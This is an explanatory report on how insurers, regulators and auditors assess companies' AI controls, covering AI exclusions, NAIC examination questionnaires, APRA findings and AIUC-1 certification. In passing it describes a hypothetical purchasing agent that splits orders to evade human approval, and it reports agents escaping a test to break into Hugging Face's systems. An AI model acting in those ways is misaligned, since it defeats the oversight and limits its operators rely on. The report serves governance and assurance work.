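
The hypothetical distributor could easily make a similar mistake. Its application might say that a human approves every purchase above $5,000. That is the company's rule, and the finance director believes it is being followed. If the purchasing agent has been splitting large orders into small ones, the statement is false. The insurer may not discover this until the distributor makes a claim, and by then the distributor may have paid years of premiums for cover that the insurer can dispute. It would be safer for the application to state the rule, when someone last tested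 it and what they found.

Travelers issued the policy in April and, by its own account, learned how ICS really used authentication only after the attack in May. A policy therefore doesn't prove to other assessors that the insurer checked the controls described in the application.

### Cover and exclusions in 2026

Many business policies don't mention AI but may still cover losses it causes, which the industry calls silent AI cover. For example, the law firm Jones Day (2026) advises policyholders that cyber or property insurance may pay for lost business when an AI logistics system fails. The hypothetical distributor's general liability policy, which covers injury to other people and damage to their property, might pay for the restaurant fire. The insurer probably set the premium without considering that an AI agent would give the advice.

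Insurers are now trying to limit this unpriced risk. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that much of the US industry uses. It published a set of optional generative-AI exclusions in July 2025, and its exclusion for general liability policies took effect on 1 January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of the three versions:

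- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes harms such as defamation) arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 excludes only the personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that covers products and completed work.

The forms define generative AI broadly. According to Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, CG 40 47 defines it as a machine-learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". The agent that gave the advice about the gas oven would almost certainly meet this definition, so the insurer could refuse to pay for the fire under CG 40 47. It couldn't refuse on that ground under CG 40 48, which does not exclude property damage.

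An exclusion for claims "arising out of" AI use can also apply when AI made only a small contribution. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes gives the example of a building contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply.

Some insurers have gone further than ISO. The US insurer W.R. Berkley filed a form with regulators that would bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. The insurer could invoke it whenever a claimant alleged that AI was involved. The law firm Haynes Boone found similarly broad wording about generative AI in an actual policy, and tells policyholders that such clauses are negotiable. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle,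 chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" from broad exclusions. Marsh has an interest in keeping cover available because brokers earn money by arranging it.

#### Exclusions filed and exclusions applied

US insurers generally file new wording with state regulators before they use it in ordinary policies. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative-AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. One insurer can create dozens of these records by filing in many states and for several kinds of policy, so the total doesn't show how many companies have lost cover.

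More than 60 insurance groups have filed AI exclusions, though not all have implemented them (Phillips, 2026, in *Viewpoint*). AIG, for instance, has filed one but said it had no current plans to use it. CSIS cites a report that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damages, but approval allows an insurer to use the wording without requiring it to. A company can check whether an exclusion affects it by reading its policy, including any endorsements (amendments) the insurer attaches at renewal.

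Exclusions also vary with the type of insurance. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* found in August 2026 that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI. The Australian insurer QBE said it would still cover an ordinary cyber incident if AI had caused it. In December, *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the UK law firm Stewarts, said that insurers had not yet widely adopted AI exclusions that would leave the victim of an attack like the one on Hugging Face without cyber cover. In that attack, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

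A company that operates an AI agent is in a weaker position to claim on cyber insurance than the agent's victim. Cyber policies usually require a security event, such as unauthorised access. If a distributor gives an agent access to its customer records and the agent emails them to the wrong people, the distributor's insurer might argue that nobody broke in. Verisk told Reuters that when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, some insurers may treat this as a non-cyber event. By July 2026, ISO was drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents.

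A table in the CSIS report sets 14 AI risks against eight types of insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count is a poor measure of the gaps in coverage, because insurers design each type of policy for particular losses. Nobody expects a property policy to pay for defamation, and a similar table for fires or fraud would also show many exclusions. A more useful test is whether at least one policy covers each risk.

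#### Policies written for AI

A few insurers sell cover that names AI losses explicitly. The table draws on CSIS, Hindustan Times and National Law Review.

| Insurer | What the policy covers | Limit or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | An AI system performing worse than an agreed measure | Up to $50 million |
| Armilla, backed by Lloyd's syndicates | Poor performance, false outputs and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million |
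| AXA XL | Corrupted training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | For medium-sized and large companies |
| Cowbell | Agents exceeding their authority, exposing data or giving unsafe outputs | For smaller US businesses, from January 2027 |

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also developed the AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents, offers up to $50 million in cover per customer. These limits would be ample for the hypothetical distributor's $5 million fire, provided the policy covered property damage. But the distributor probably couldn't buy AXA XL's cover, because it rents its model.

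AI laboratories face a much larger shortfall. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to a copyright settlement of $1.5 billion. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, told Hindustan Times that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells it. A laboratory can set up its own insurance company, called a captive, but it then keeps most of the risk itself.

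Deployers can't rely on the developer to pay instead. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the hypothetical distributor pays a developer $120,000 a year on similar terms, it could recover at most $120,000 of a $5 million loss. Several developers make exceptions for intellectual property claims, but these wouldn't cover a fire.

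### Why an exclusion is weak evidence about one company

If the hypothetical distributor's policy excludes AI, the insurer is more likely to have added the same exclusion to a whole class of policies than to have had an expert examine the distributor's agents and find them unsafe. An investor who learns of the exclusion might mistake it for such a finding. An insurer can have good reasons to exclude AI across a class of policies even when many of its customers control their AI well.

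Insurers have few past claims to learn from. A company with a 2% yearly chance of a serious loss will have one about once in fifty years, so an insurer needs many similar customers before it can tell whether a control works. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker, concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers don't model, underwrite or price AI risks.

The losses also differ greatly in size. CSIS compares a chatbot error that cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, a $25 million deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. It attributes all three to the same kind of failure, which is doubtful because the fraud was a crime against Arup and the settlement concerned copyright. The comparison is better evidence that "AI risk" combines several risks that insurers would need to price separately.

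In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, assessed generative AI against nine standard criteria for insurability. It found that AI failed three and had significant difficulties with five. CSIS's two lists of the failed criteria both include poor information and the size of the largest possible loss, but they differ on the third.

#### Losses that arrive together

The largest possible loss is a problem because many companies use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies like the hypothetical distributor, each with a 2% chance a year of a $5 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 20 a year, costing $100 million. In about 19 years out of 20, there will be between 12 and 29 losses, costing between $60 million and $145 million. If each company pays a $200,000 premium, the insurer collects $200 million and can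 comfortably cover those losses.

Now suppose that half of each company's risk comes from a model they all share. Each year, every company still has a 1% chance of a loss of its own, and there is a 1% chance that a faulty update to the model causes a loss at all 1,000. The average yearly cost is still roughly $100 million, but in one year in a hundred the insurer owes $5 billion, which is 25 years of premiums. Adding more customers who use the same model makes that shared loss larger.

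The distributor could protect itself from a bad update by checking answers about gas, but the insurer could still face claims from its 999 other customers. It might therefore exclude AI from every policy, or offer each company a low limit, even if it found nothing wrong at the distributor. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers can't afford for one AI provider's mistake to become "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

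No one knows how often a fault in one AI model would cause losses at many insured companies at once. CSIS cites the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when one faulty software update disrupted organisations around the world, as a precedent in ordinary software. A shared AI model might fail less uniformly, because companies give it different instructions, permissions and tasks. An insurer could reduce its exposure by covering customers that use models from different developers, but there are only a handful of leading developers.

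#### Competition for premiums

The presence of cover is also hard to interpret, because insurers compete for customers. An insurer that asks difficult questions or demands expensive tests may lose business to a rival that asks only for a signature.

When cyber insurance was developing, people in government and industry expected insurers to use claims data to find out which controls worked and then reward customers for adopting them, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security. LawAI, a legal research institute, says competition might encourage this because an insurer that reduces its customers' losses can charge lower premiums and win more business.

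Cyber insurers mostly competed on price and breadth of cover, and their security requirements stayed shallow and unevenly enforced, according to a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that CSIS summarises. Kenneally is more positive, and credits insurers' requirements with speeding up the adoption of multi-factor authentication. Both accounts could be right, since requiring a control is easier than checking that companies use it everywhere, as Travelers found with ICS.

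An assessor can learn more from how an insurer treated one company than from the state of the market. If an underwriter tested the hypothetical distributor's customer-service agent, found dangerous answers about gas and withdrew an offer of cover, that would be a warning about the distributor in particular. If the underwriter gave a discount after watching the distributor's engineers catch planted errors, that would be good evidence in the distributor's favour. An investor could ask the distributor for the policy, the underwriter's questions, the distributor's answers and any test results.

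## How do regulators examine AI controls?

A regulator with examination powers can demand documents, question the staff who run AI systems, compare a company with its competitors and order it to make changes. A company that dislikes an insurer's questions can withhold its records and buy cover elsewhere, but it has no such choice with its regulator.

### What examination powers add

The power to demand documents is most useful when a company doesn't know, or won't say, what AI it uses. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep*, a guide to what US state bank supervisors may ask, notes that an institution claiming to use no AI could still have to produce its software inventory, supplier list and records of recent platform changes. A supplier may have added AI in a routine update, or staff may be using tools that nobody approved. An examiner with the same records from the hypothetical distributor could find the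 30 agents missing from its register without relying on management to look for them.

Interviews help where the records are ambiguous, as approval logs are. An examiner can ask the distributor's approver how many orders they handle in an hour, what they look at and when they last rejected one. The answers don't prove much by themselves, but the examiner can use them to decide which records to read next.

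A regulator can also compare companies. Suppose the hypothetical distributor reports 200 agents and five rivals of similar size each report about 400. The distributor may use less AI, but the examiner has a reason to check its register. The comparison works only if all six companies count agents in the same way, so regulators need a common set of questions.

A regulator can make a company act on an examination's findings. NAIC (2026) lists actions a regulator might take against an insurer over an AI model, ranging from an informal agreement to restitution, fines, third-party monitoring and an order to stop. An insurer or auditor that finds the same problem at a client can usually only withdraw, charge more or report it.

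Most companies never face this kind of routine examination, unlike banks and insurers, which supervisors visit regularly. A data protection authority might investigate the hypothetical kitchen equipment distributor after one of its agents exposed customers' details, but no official would check its purchasing approvals in an ordinary year. The distributor can still illustrate how the questions work.

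### The NAIC's questions for insurers

US states regulate insurance, and their commissioners write common guidance through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). According to Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus* (2026), the NAIC holds that an insurer has the same legal obligations whether a person, an algorithm or an outside supplier makes a decision. The NAIC's 2023 bulletin sets out what regulators expect of insurers that use AI, and roughly half the states have adopted it, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*.

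The NAIC then began writing questions that examiners could use to check whether insurers meet those expectations. It first called them the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and later renamed them the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, because they add to examiners' existing handbooks. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026) points out that the supplement is not a product certification, a rating system or a new law, so an insurer can't pass it.

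Version 5.0, which the NAIC published for comment on 31 August 2026, has four questionnaires, called exhibits. The last column of the table gives hypothetical answers for the distributor.

| Exhibit | What regulators ask | A hypothetical answer |
|---|---|---|
| A: extent of use | How many AI systems the company uses in each part of its business, how many are new, and how many models directly affect consumers or have a material financial impact | 200 agents, of which 46 can spend money or change records without approval |
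| B: governance | Who maintains the AI programme, what the board hears and how often, how staff find and resolve errors, and whether the people who test a system are independent of those who built it | A human approves every purchase above $5,000, and the board receives a page of figures each quarter |
| C: high-risk models | Each model's version, purpose, limits, origin and last test date, and any action a regulator has taken over it | The purchasing agent, whose model has changed three times since its last full test |
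| D: data | Which kinds of data each model uses, and whether they come from the company or a supplier | Order history from the company's own records and prices from its suppliers |

Exhibit D lists 24 kinds of data, including criminal convictions, voice analysis and social media. Most would be irrelevant to a distributor, but they matter in insurance because a model could use them to charge some people unfairly or refuse them cover.

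Regulators may send Exhibit A first and stop there if the company makes little use of AI or uses it only for low-risk tasks. This spares small users a lot of work, but a company with an incomplete register may avoid the harder questions. For example, if the hypothetical distributor's sales team had set up an unregistered agent that negotiates prices, an examiner who relied on Exhibit A would have no reason to ask about it.

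In Exhibit B, an insurer can describe its governance in prose or complete a checklist. The checklist has a column for the document and page that cover each point, so an examiner can read the policy itself instead of a summary. The prose version includes some more probing questions, such as whether a system handles a high volume of transactions, whether a human is involved and whether the company cut staff when it introduced the system. An insurer that kept human review but dismissed half the reviewers would have to disclose both.

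#### Who decides which systems matter?

The company has much influence over which systems an examiner looks at closely. It sets the criteria for calling a model high-risk in Exhibit C. In version 5.0, regulators could also let it choose the materiality threshold, the amount above which a financial effect counts as important.

Suppose the hypothetical distributor sets a materiality threshold of $300,000 a year. The purchasing agent's faulty large orders would cost $400,000 a year if nobody checked them, and the approver's checks reduce the expected loss to $160,000. If the distributor compares the $160,000 with its threshold, the purchasing agent doesn't count as material and the examiner may never ask about it.

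The NAIC asks companies for their inherent risk, which is the risk before any controls. On that basis, the relevant figure is $400,000, and the purchasing agent stays in the examination. Without this rule, a company could keep an examiner from testing a control by making an untested claim about it.

### The pilot and the insurers' objections

Insurers' trade groups were heavily criticising the NAIC's AI evaluation project in December 2025, according to Hilton in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. Regulators nevertheless began a pilot in March 2026 in California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Each state chose which insurers to question, and regulators planned to concentrate on companies based in their own state, according to NAIC minutes from February. The law firm Foley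 & Lardner told insurers to treat a request as they would the early stage of an examination, in *What to Do If You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*.

Some of the 12 states added the questions to examinations they had already planned, some sent a separate questionnaire, and all of them could change or add questions. According to the NAIC, some states had not sent any questions by July because they were waiting for their next examinations. Officials from the states met almost every week to compare experiences, and the NAIC surveyed the participating insurers until 30 September. This was a reasonable way to find out which questions confused people, but a poor way to compare insurers, because companies in different states might have answered different questions at different times.

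The NAIC's August update describes how states used the questions but gives no figures on how well insurers controlled their AI. The pilot's public results are therefore mostly changes to the questions.

Version 6.0 drew more than 20 comment letters in a 14-day consultation that closed on 30 October. Much of the argument concerned generalised linear models, statistical formulas that can estimate, for example, how a driver's age affects the chance of an accident. Insurers wanted regulators to leave these out because state officials already see them when companies file their rates. According to Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), the working group responded in Version 7.0 by letting regulators exclude these models, along with other fixed and transparent formulas, without requiring them to.

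The working group made other concessions. It limited Exhibit D to the data in high-risk models. It also removed two questions from Exhibit C, a separate one about agentic AI and one about testing for proxy relationships, in which seemingly neutral data, such as a postcode, stands in for a characteristic such as race. Industry groups had opposed the proxy question. Removing it shortens the exhibit, but examiners concerned about discrimination will now have to think to ask it themselves.

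Regulators refused to drop questions about how an insurer discovers unsanctioned AI, how it governs general-purpose assistants and when it starts treating one as high-risk, despite complaints that these questions could reach routine office software. The commenters are right about the burden, but every other answer depends on the company knowing which systems it has. Without these questions, regulators would miss cases like the 30 unregistered agents at the hypothetical distributor.

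#### The November meeting

The working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's Fall National Meeting. Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026) confirms that the meeting took place in Dallas from 14 to 17 November, but its summary covers investments and capital. Legal 500's article, dated the day after the meeting ended, still describes adoption as planned, so these sources do not establish that version 7.0 was adopted.

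The vote has limited legal effect. The exhibits are optional for regulators even after adoption, and the pilot states had been using earlier versions since March under existing powers. NAIC told participants that these states could also take other action on AI during the pilot. Adoption would mainly make examiners in other states more likely to ask the same questions. Mondaq expects the supplement to become the standard framework for such inquiries, including for insurers based outside the pilot states.

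### What Australia's regulator found

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and superannuation (pension) trustees that together hold about A$9.8 trillion. In late 2025 it carried out a targeted review of how large firms across all the industries it regulates were deploying and governing AI. It summarised its findings in a letter to the industry on 30 April 2026, warning that governance, risk management, assurance and operational resilience aren't keeping up with the scale, speed and complexity of AI adoption (APRA, 2026).

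APRA found that boards were strongly interested in what AI could do for their firms, but many lacked the technical literacy to challenge management about its risks. This finding is more serious than the low rates of board oversight disclosed in proxy statements, because APRA can see inside the firms. A board may have a committee, a policy and a regular report and still not know which questions to ask. For example, if a director of the hypothetical distributor hears that "a human reviews large orders", they need to know enough to ask whether the purchasing agent can split a large order into smaller ones that avoid review.

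Some firms relied heavily on one AI provider for several purposes and had incomplete plans for losing it. If the distributor's purchasing, delivery and customer-service agents all ran on one developer's model, an outage would stop all three, and staff who could cover for one might not be able to cover for all three at once. When suppliers had built AI into larger software products, firms also couldn't always tell where models were in use, how developers had trained them or when they changed, so they couldn't fully assess the risk.

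Perhaps APRA's most useful finding for other assessors is that firms often divided their checks on AI between separate teams. AI risks cut across cyber security, privacy, procurement and operational resilience, so controls can fail even when the team responsible for each subject does its work properly. At the hypothetical distributor, the security team might confirm that the purchasing agent's login is safe, the legal team might approve the developer's contract and the finance team might check the budget, without anyone testing whether the approver notices a wrong quantity.

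APRA proposed no new requirements "at this stage". It expected firms to manage AI under its existing standards on information security, operational risk, governance and data risk. It also expected them to get significantly better at closing the gap between the power of their technology and their ability to monitor and control it. It told them to find and fix software weaknesses much faster, because frontier models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could help attackers discover them.

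Firms can't treat the letter as just advice, because the standards behind it are binding and APRA can return to check. But "significant improvement" is hard to measure without a starting point, and APRA's summary has no figures. Nobody outside APRA can tell whether "many" boards means a third of them or nearly all, or whether a particular bank was among the weak ones. APRA has since published a joint paper with ASIC, the Australian securities regulator. ASIC had earlier compared firms' use of AI with their governance.

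### Laws that oblige companies to keep evidence

Examiners can read only the records that someone has kept. Several new laws require companies to create records about their AI, but many of these requirements have not yet taken effect.

| Law | Evidence it creates | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Logs, named overseers and incident reports | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
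| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documents and test results that the European Commission can demand | Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits | From 2028 |

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct duties for deployers. Under Article 26, a company that uses a high-risk system must assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it. The company must monitor the system and, if it appears to present a risk, suspend its use and notify the authorities. It must also report serious incidents and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. An examiner could ask for the training records, the logs and evidence that the overseer had used the power to stop the system.

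High-risk uses under the Act include screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. The Act protects people's health, safety and rights, so the hypothetical distributor's purchasing agent probably isn't high-risk, even though it could lose the company a lot of money. An agent that ranked applicants for the distributor's warehouse jobs would be high-risk.

According to National Law Review, an EU amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Until 2 December 2027, a deployer that keeps no logs of its recruitment agent isn't breaching Article 26, though it may be breaching data protection or employment law.

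The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, are already in force. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For now, then, the Act lets EU officials examine the developer of the distributor's model much more closely than the distributor's use of it, and examining the model wouldn't reveal that the distributor's approver misses 40% of faulty orders.

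#### The US states

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, to publish their frameworks for managing severe risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of establishing that one has occurred. A published framework lets anyone compare what a developer promised with what it later did, but doesn't show whether the developer follows the framework day to day.

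Illinois deals with that weakness more directly by requiring annual audits from 2028. How much the audits reveal will depend on who chooses the auditors and what they are allowed to test.

Two California bills address AI auditors and certifiers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and given certified developers some protection from injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Legislators have since amended both bills, so a company should check the current text and legal status before relying on either.

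If an SB 813 certificate protects a developer in court, developers will prefer the body that grants one most easily. The state would have to supervise the certifiers closely to prevent this. AB 1405's register would help outsiders identify an auditor, but enrolment isn't evidence of skill.

State laws may also have to fit around a federal one. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that on 22 November the National Governors Association asked Congress for a national framework. The governors want the federal government to oversee national and international risks, and the states to keep control over AI in areas they already regulate. That would leave insurance to the states, but frontier models might come under federal oversight. Federal law would then be more likely to override the New York and Illinois laws than the NAIC's examinations.

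#### The White House accord

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord also provides for a board committee.

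These steps resemble what a regulator might require, but they are voluntary. A company that fails to answer the European Commission's demand for documents risks a fine, whereas one that gives its auditor too little access under the accord risks only criticism if someone finds out.

The auditor also has a weaker position than a state examiner, who doesn't need the company's goodwill to see its records. NPR reports that without uniform rules, outside evaluators face an unequal relationship with AI companies and potential conflicts of interest. An evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason not to offend it.

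The main public step since then was Trump's choice of Jay Clayton on 4 October to head a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Trump had said he would name someone to oversee the accord, but an appointment doesn't by itself create a power to inspect companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had already said they were expanding their work with outside evaluators after a series of incidents, so an assessor shouldn't attribute everything they do next to the accord. Better evidence would be a named auditor, a description of its access and a published finding unfavourable to the company.

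### Do examiners only see paperwork?

The NAIC's four exhibits are questionnaires, and a company with good writers may answer them better than a company with good controls. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, told the NAIC's working group in August that two companies can have the same policy and very different governance in practice. When he asks insurers about governance, their most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop, but he hears this mostly in conversation and has seen little documentation of it.

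Regulators have responded by asking for evidence as well as answers. Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* (2026) advises insurers to be ready to show how their controls operate in practice. Under version 7.0, examiners consider whether a human reviewer has real authority to reverse or escalate a decision and the experience to judge the AI tool. They also consider whether measures such as override rates show that the review works.

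Examiners can expose some false answers with little work by checking supporting documents. Suppose the hypothetical distributor tells an examiner that a human approves every large order before it goes out, but one in twenty goes out before approval. If the examiner picks 60 large orders at random and compares when each was approved with when it went out, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will contradict the claim.

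Neither the same 60 records nor override rates can establish whether the approver notices mistakes. The examiner would need to watch the approver at work or plant some faulty orders. Several commenters proposed formal rules about what evidence examiners should require, but the NAIC's working group declined to adopt them. Examiners must instead use their existing handbooks to decide when a company's own statement is enough evidence. An examiner who is short of time can therefore accept a document instead of testing the control.

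Imsirovic suggested a more demanding standard that still falls short of a full test. A company should be able to produce a case in which a person challenged an AI system's result, changed it or stopped the process. It should also be able to show what it did when monitoring found a problem. One good example might be exceptional or carefully chosen, so an examiner should ask for a list of such cases and choose from it. If a company can't find a single example after a year of operation, that suggests its controls aren't working in practice.

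#### Whether examiners know enough

Examiners who have spent their careers on insurance accounts may not know how an AI agent works or what makes one more dangerous. Imsirovic gave the working group an example from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested models on multi-step cyberattacks. When the institute raised the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (small pieces of text that a model processes), performance improved by 59% without any retraining. An examiner who checked only the version number in Exhibit C would miss this improvement.

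Regulators have responded mainly by training examiners and giving them detailed instructions. The NAIC planned training alongside the pilot, and the frequent meetings let officials from 12 states learn from one another. State bank supervisors have taken a similar approach. Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026) describes a guide that their national organisation published in September. The guide contains sample questions, lists of documents to request, step-by-step procedures and separate guidance on AI agents.

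A script helps an examiner ask the right first question, but it helps less with the follow-up to a technical answer that may be evasive. The Commission's power to appoint independent experts would help more there, though even experts would have trouble. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher on AI evaluation, told NPR that results have more sources of variation as an evaluation expands from a model to a system to several agents.

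Much of what an examiner needs to know isn't technical. At the August meeting, Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada contrasted a chatbot that misinforms a customer, an error staff can correct, with an agent that irreversibly deletes an insurer's claims records to free storage space. Mary Block of Vermont compared the plan for shutting down an agent to the plan for losing a key employee. Neither point requires knowing how to train a model. An experienced examiner may be better than an AI specialist at noticing that a stop procedure depends on someone who doesn't work at weekends.

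#### Findings that stay secret

Other assessors can use examination results only if they can see them. Regulators promise to keep answers to the NAIC's exhibits confidential under each state's law, and APRA published general conclusions without naming firms or giving numbers. An investor choosing between two insurers therefore learns almost nothing from knowing that regulators have questioned both.

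Confidentiality encourages companies to give fuller answers. The exhibits cover suppliers, weaknesses and past regulatory action, and a company would disclose as little as the law allowed if it expected competitors, hackers or claimants' lawyers to see its answers. Regulators can still publish totals without identifying anyone. If 50 insurers had completed Exhibit C, the NAIC could report how many had tested their high-risk models in the past year.

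According to NAIC, one participant in a February meeting stressed the importance of regular public reporting of the pilot's feedback and experience. The association promised public updates in its *Meeting Summary Report* (2026), and it has published its drafts, minutes and timetable, which help insurers prepare for an examination. For a board or an investor, the most useful part is probably the blank questionnaire, because they can ask a company to complete it. A company may not be free to share an examiner's conclusions, but it can usually share its own inventory, test dates and records of human overrides.

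## What do independent audits and certificates establish?

A company that can't share a regulator's findings can still hire an independent auditor to examine its AI, then share the result with others. An audit checks a company or product against stated criteria, and a certificate is a short public statement that it met them. Customers and investors often see only the certificate.

Suppose the hypothetical distributor displays a certificate on its website, and a restaurant chain wants to know whether it can trust the customer-service agent's advice about gas ovens. The chain has to find out whether the auditor asked the agent thousands of difficult questions or only read the distributor's AI policy.

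### Five things that decide what an audit is worth

An audit can be no stricter than the standard behind it. If the standard requires only a written policy on AI safety, the distributor can pass without anyone testing the AI's answers. A standard that allows at most one dangerous answer in 1,000 would be much harder to meet.

The auditor also examines only the systems in scope. If the certificate covers the customer-service agent, the restaurant chain learns nothing from it about the hypothetical distributor's other 229 agents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for an audit that is right about the part it examined but misleading about the company's overall risk. A company might submit its best-behaved system, or change the tools and instructions around a model after the audit. It might guard its public product well but leave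 the model's files exposed. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, an auditor could approve the distributor's pricing and purchasing agents one at a time and miss that the purchasing agent buys more of whatever the pricing agent has discounted.

An auditor's access determines which problems they can find. An auditor who can only question a company's AI customer-service agent can count its bad answers, but won't discover that the engineer who checked those answers has left. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators of leading AI models had the same access as ordinary users. They want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do.

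An auditor's independence depends on who chooses and pays them, what other business they do with the company, and whether they can publish unfavourable findings. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. They recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, work on standard terms, and wait before moving between auditing and the industry.

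Finally, an audit covers a period, which may be a single day. An auditor who visits the distributor only on 1 March can't tell whether staff followed its approval rule from then until August. Even a thorough audit goes out of date, and for AI this can happen within days if the company changes the system.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a management system

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It requires the organisation to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what goes wrong. Independent certification bodies check whether the organisation meets these requirements and issue certificates, which normally last three years, with a smaller audit each year.

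The organisation decides which of its activities the management system covers. It must also say which of the standard's listed controls it has left out and why. A customer therefore needs to read the scope printed on the certificate, and ideally the list of controls too.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is reasonable evidence that somebody at the hypothetical distributor is responsible for AI risk and follows a procedure for assessing it. A good auditor might also notice the 30 agents missing from the register. But the distributor could follow every procedure and still run an agent that gives dangerous advice. Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026) points out that ISO 42001 doesn't by itself provide technical testing. Drata has an interest in saying this because it sells compliance software that supports a rival standard, but the point follows from what ISO 42001 covers.

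### AIUC-1 certifies an agent

AIUC-1 is a voluntary standard for AI agents from AIUC, the start-up that also sells AI insurance. An unofficial guide, Adversis' *Navigate 51 Requirements Across 6 Principles*, lists 51 requirements, some mandatory and some optional, and gives a frequency for each. They come under six headings, which arc42's *AIUC-1* describes:

- data and privacy
- security against attack and unauthorised access
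- safety, meaning the prevention of harmful actions
- reliability, including recovery from errors
- accountability, including logs and human oversight
- society, which covers ethics, social norms and regulation

A company must supply documents and let testers try to break its agent. Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that the tests try to make agents fail, invent facts, leak data or act dangerously. This testing is more useful to the distributor's customers than a review of its policies, because it could reveal that the customer-service agent gives a wrong answer when asked how to connect a gas oven.

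Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR it is very hard to ensure that test results are much use outside the specific settings of the test. For example, a real cook might describe an old oven badly during a busy evening, in a way that no tester thought of.

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. An unsigned online reference, *AIUC-1*, records that the first revision of 2026 modified 26 requirements and began labelling evidence as legal, technical, operational or third-party. According to CraftedTrust's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026*, the second revision, on 15 April, updated or added 14 requirements and 23 controls. It focused on agents' permissions, their connections to software tools, and risks from suppliers.

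Frequent revision helps the standard keep up with new kinds of failure, but it makes certificates harder to compare, because two companies certified six months apart may have met noticeably different requirements. A customer should ask which quarter's version the auditor used and which optional requirements the company chose to meet.

It also matters who did the audit. At AIUC's launch in July 2025, Goldman described a company that would provide the standard, the audits and the insurance. A year later, Drata described a scheme of technical testing, certification support and "accredited audits", with optional insurance. Using an outside audit firm makes the scheme more independent, but a firm that needs AIUC's approval to do the audits still has some reason to please AIUC.

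### Four levels of assurance for AI developers

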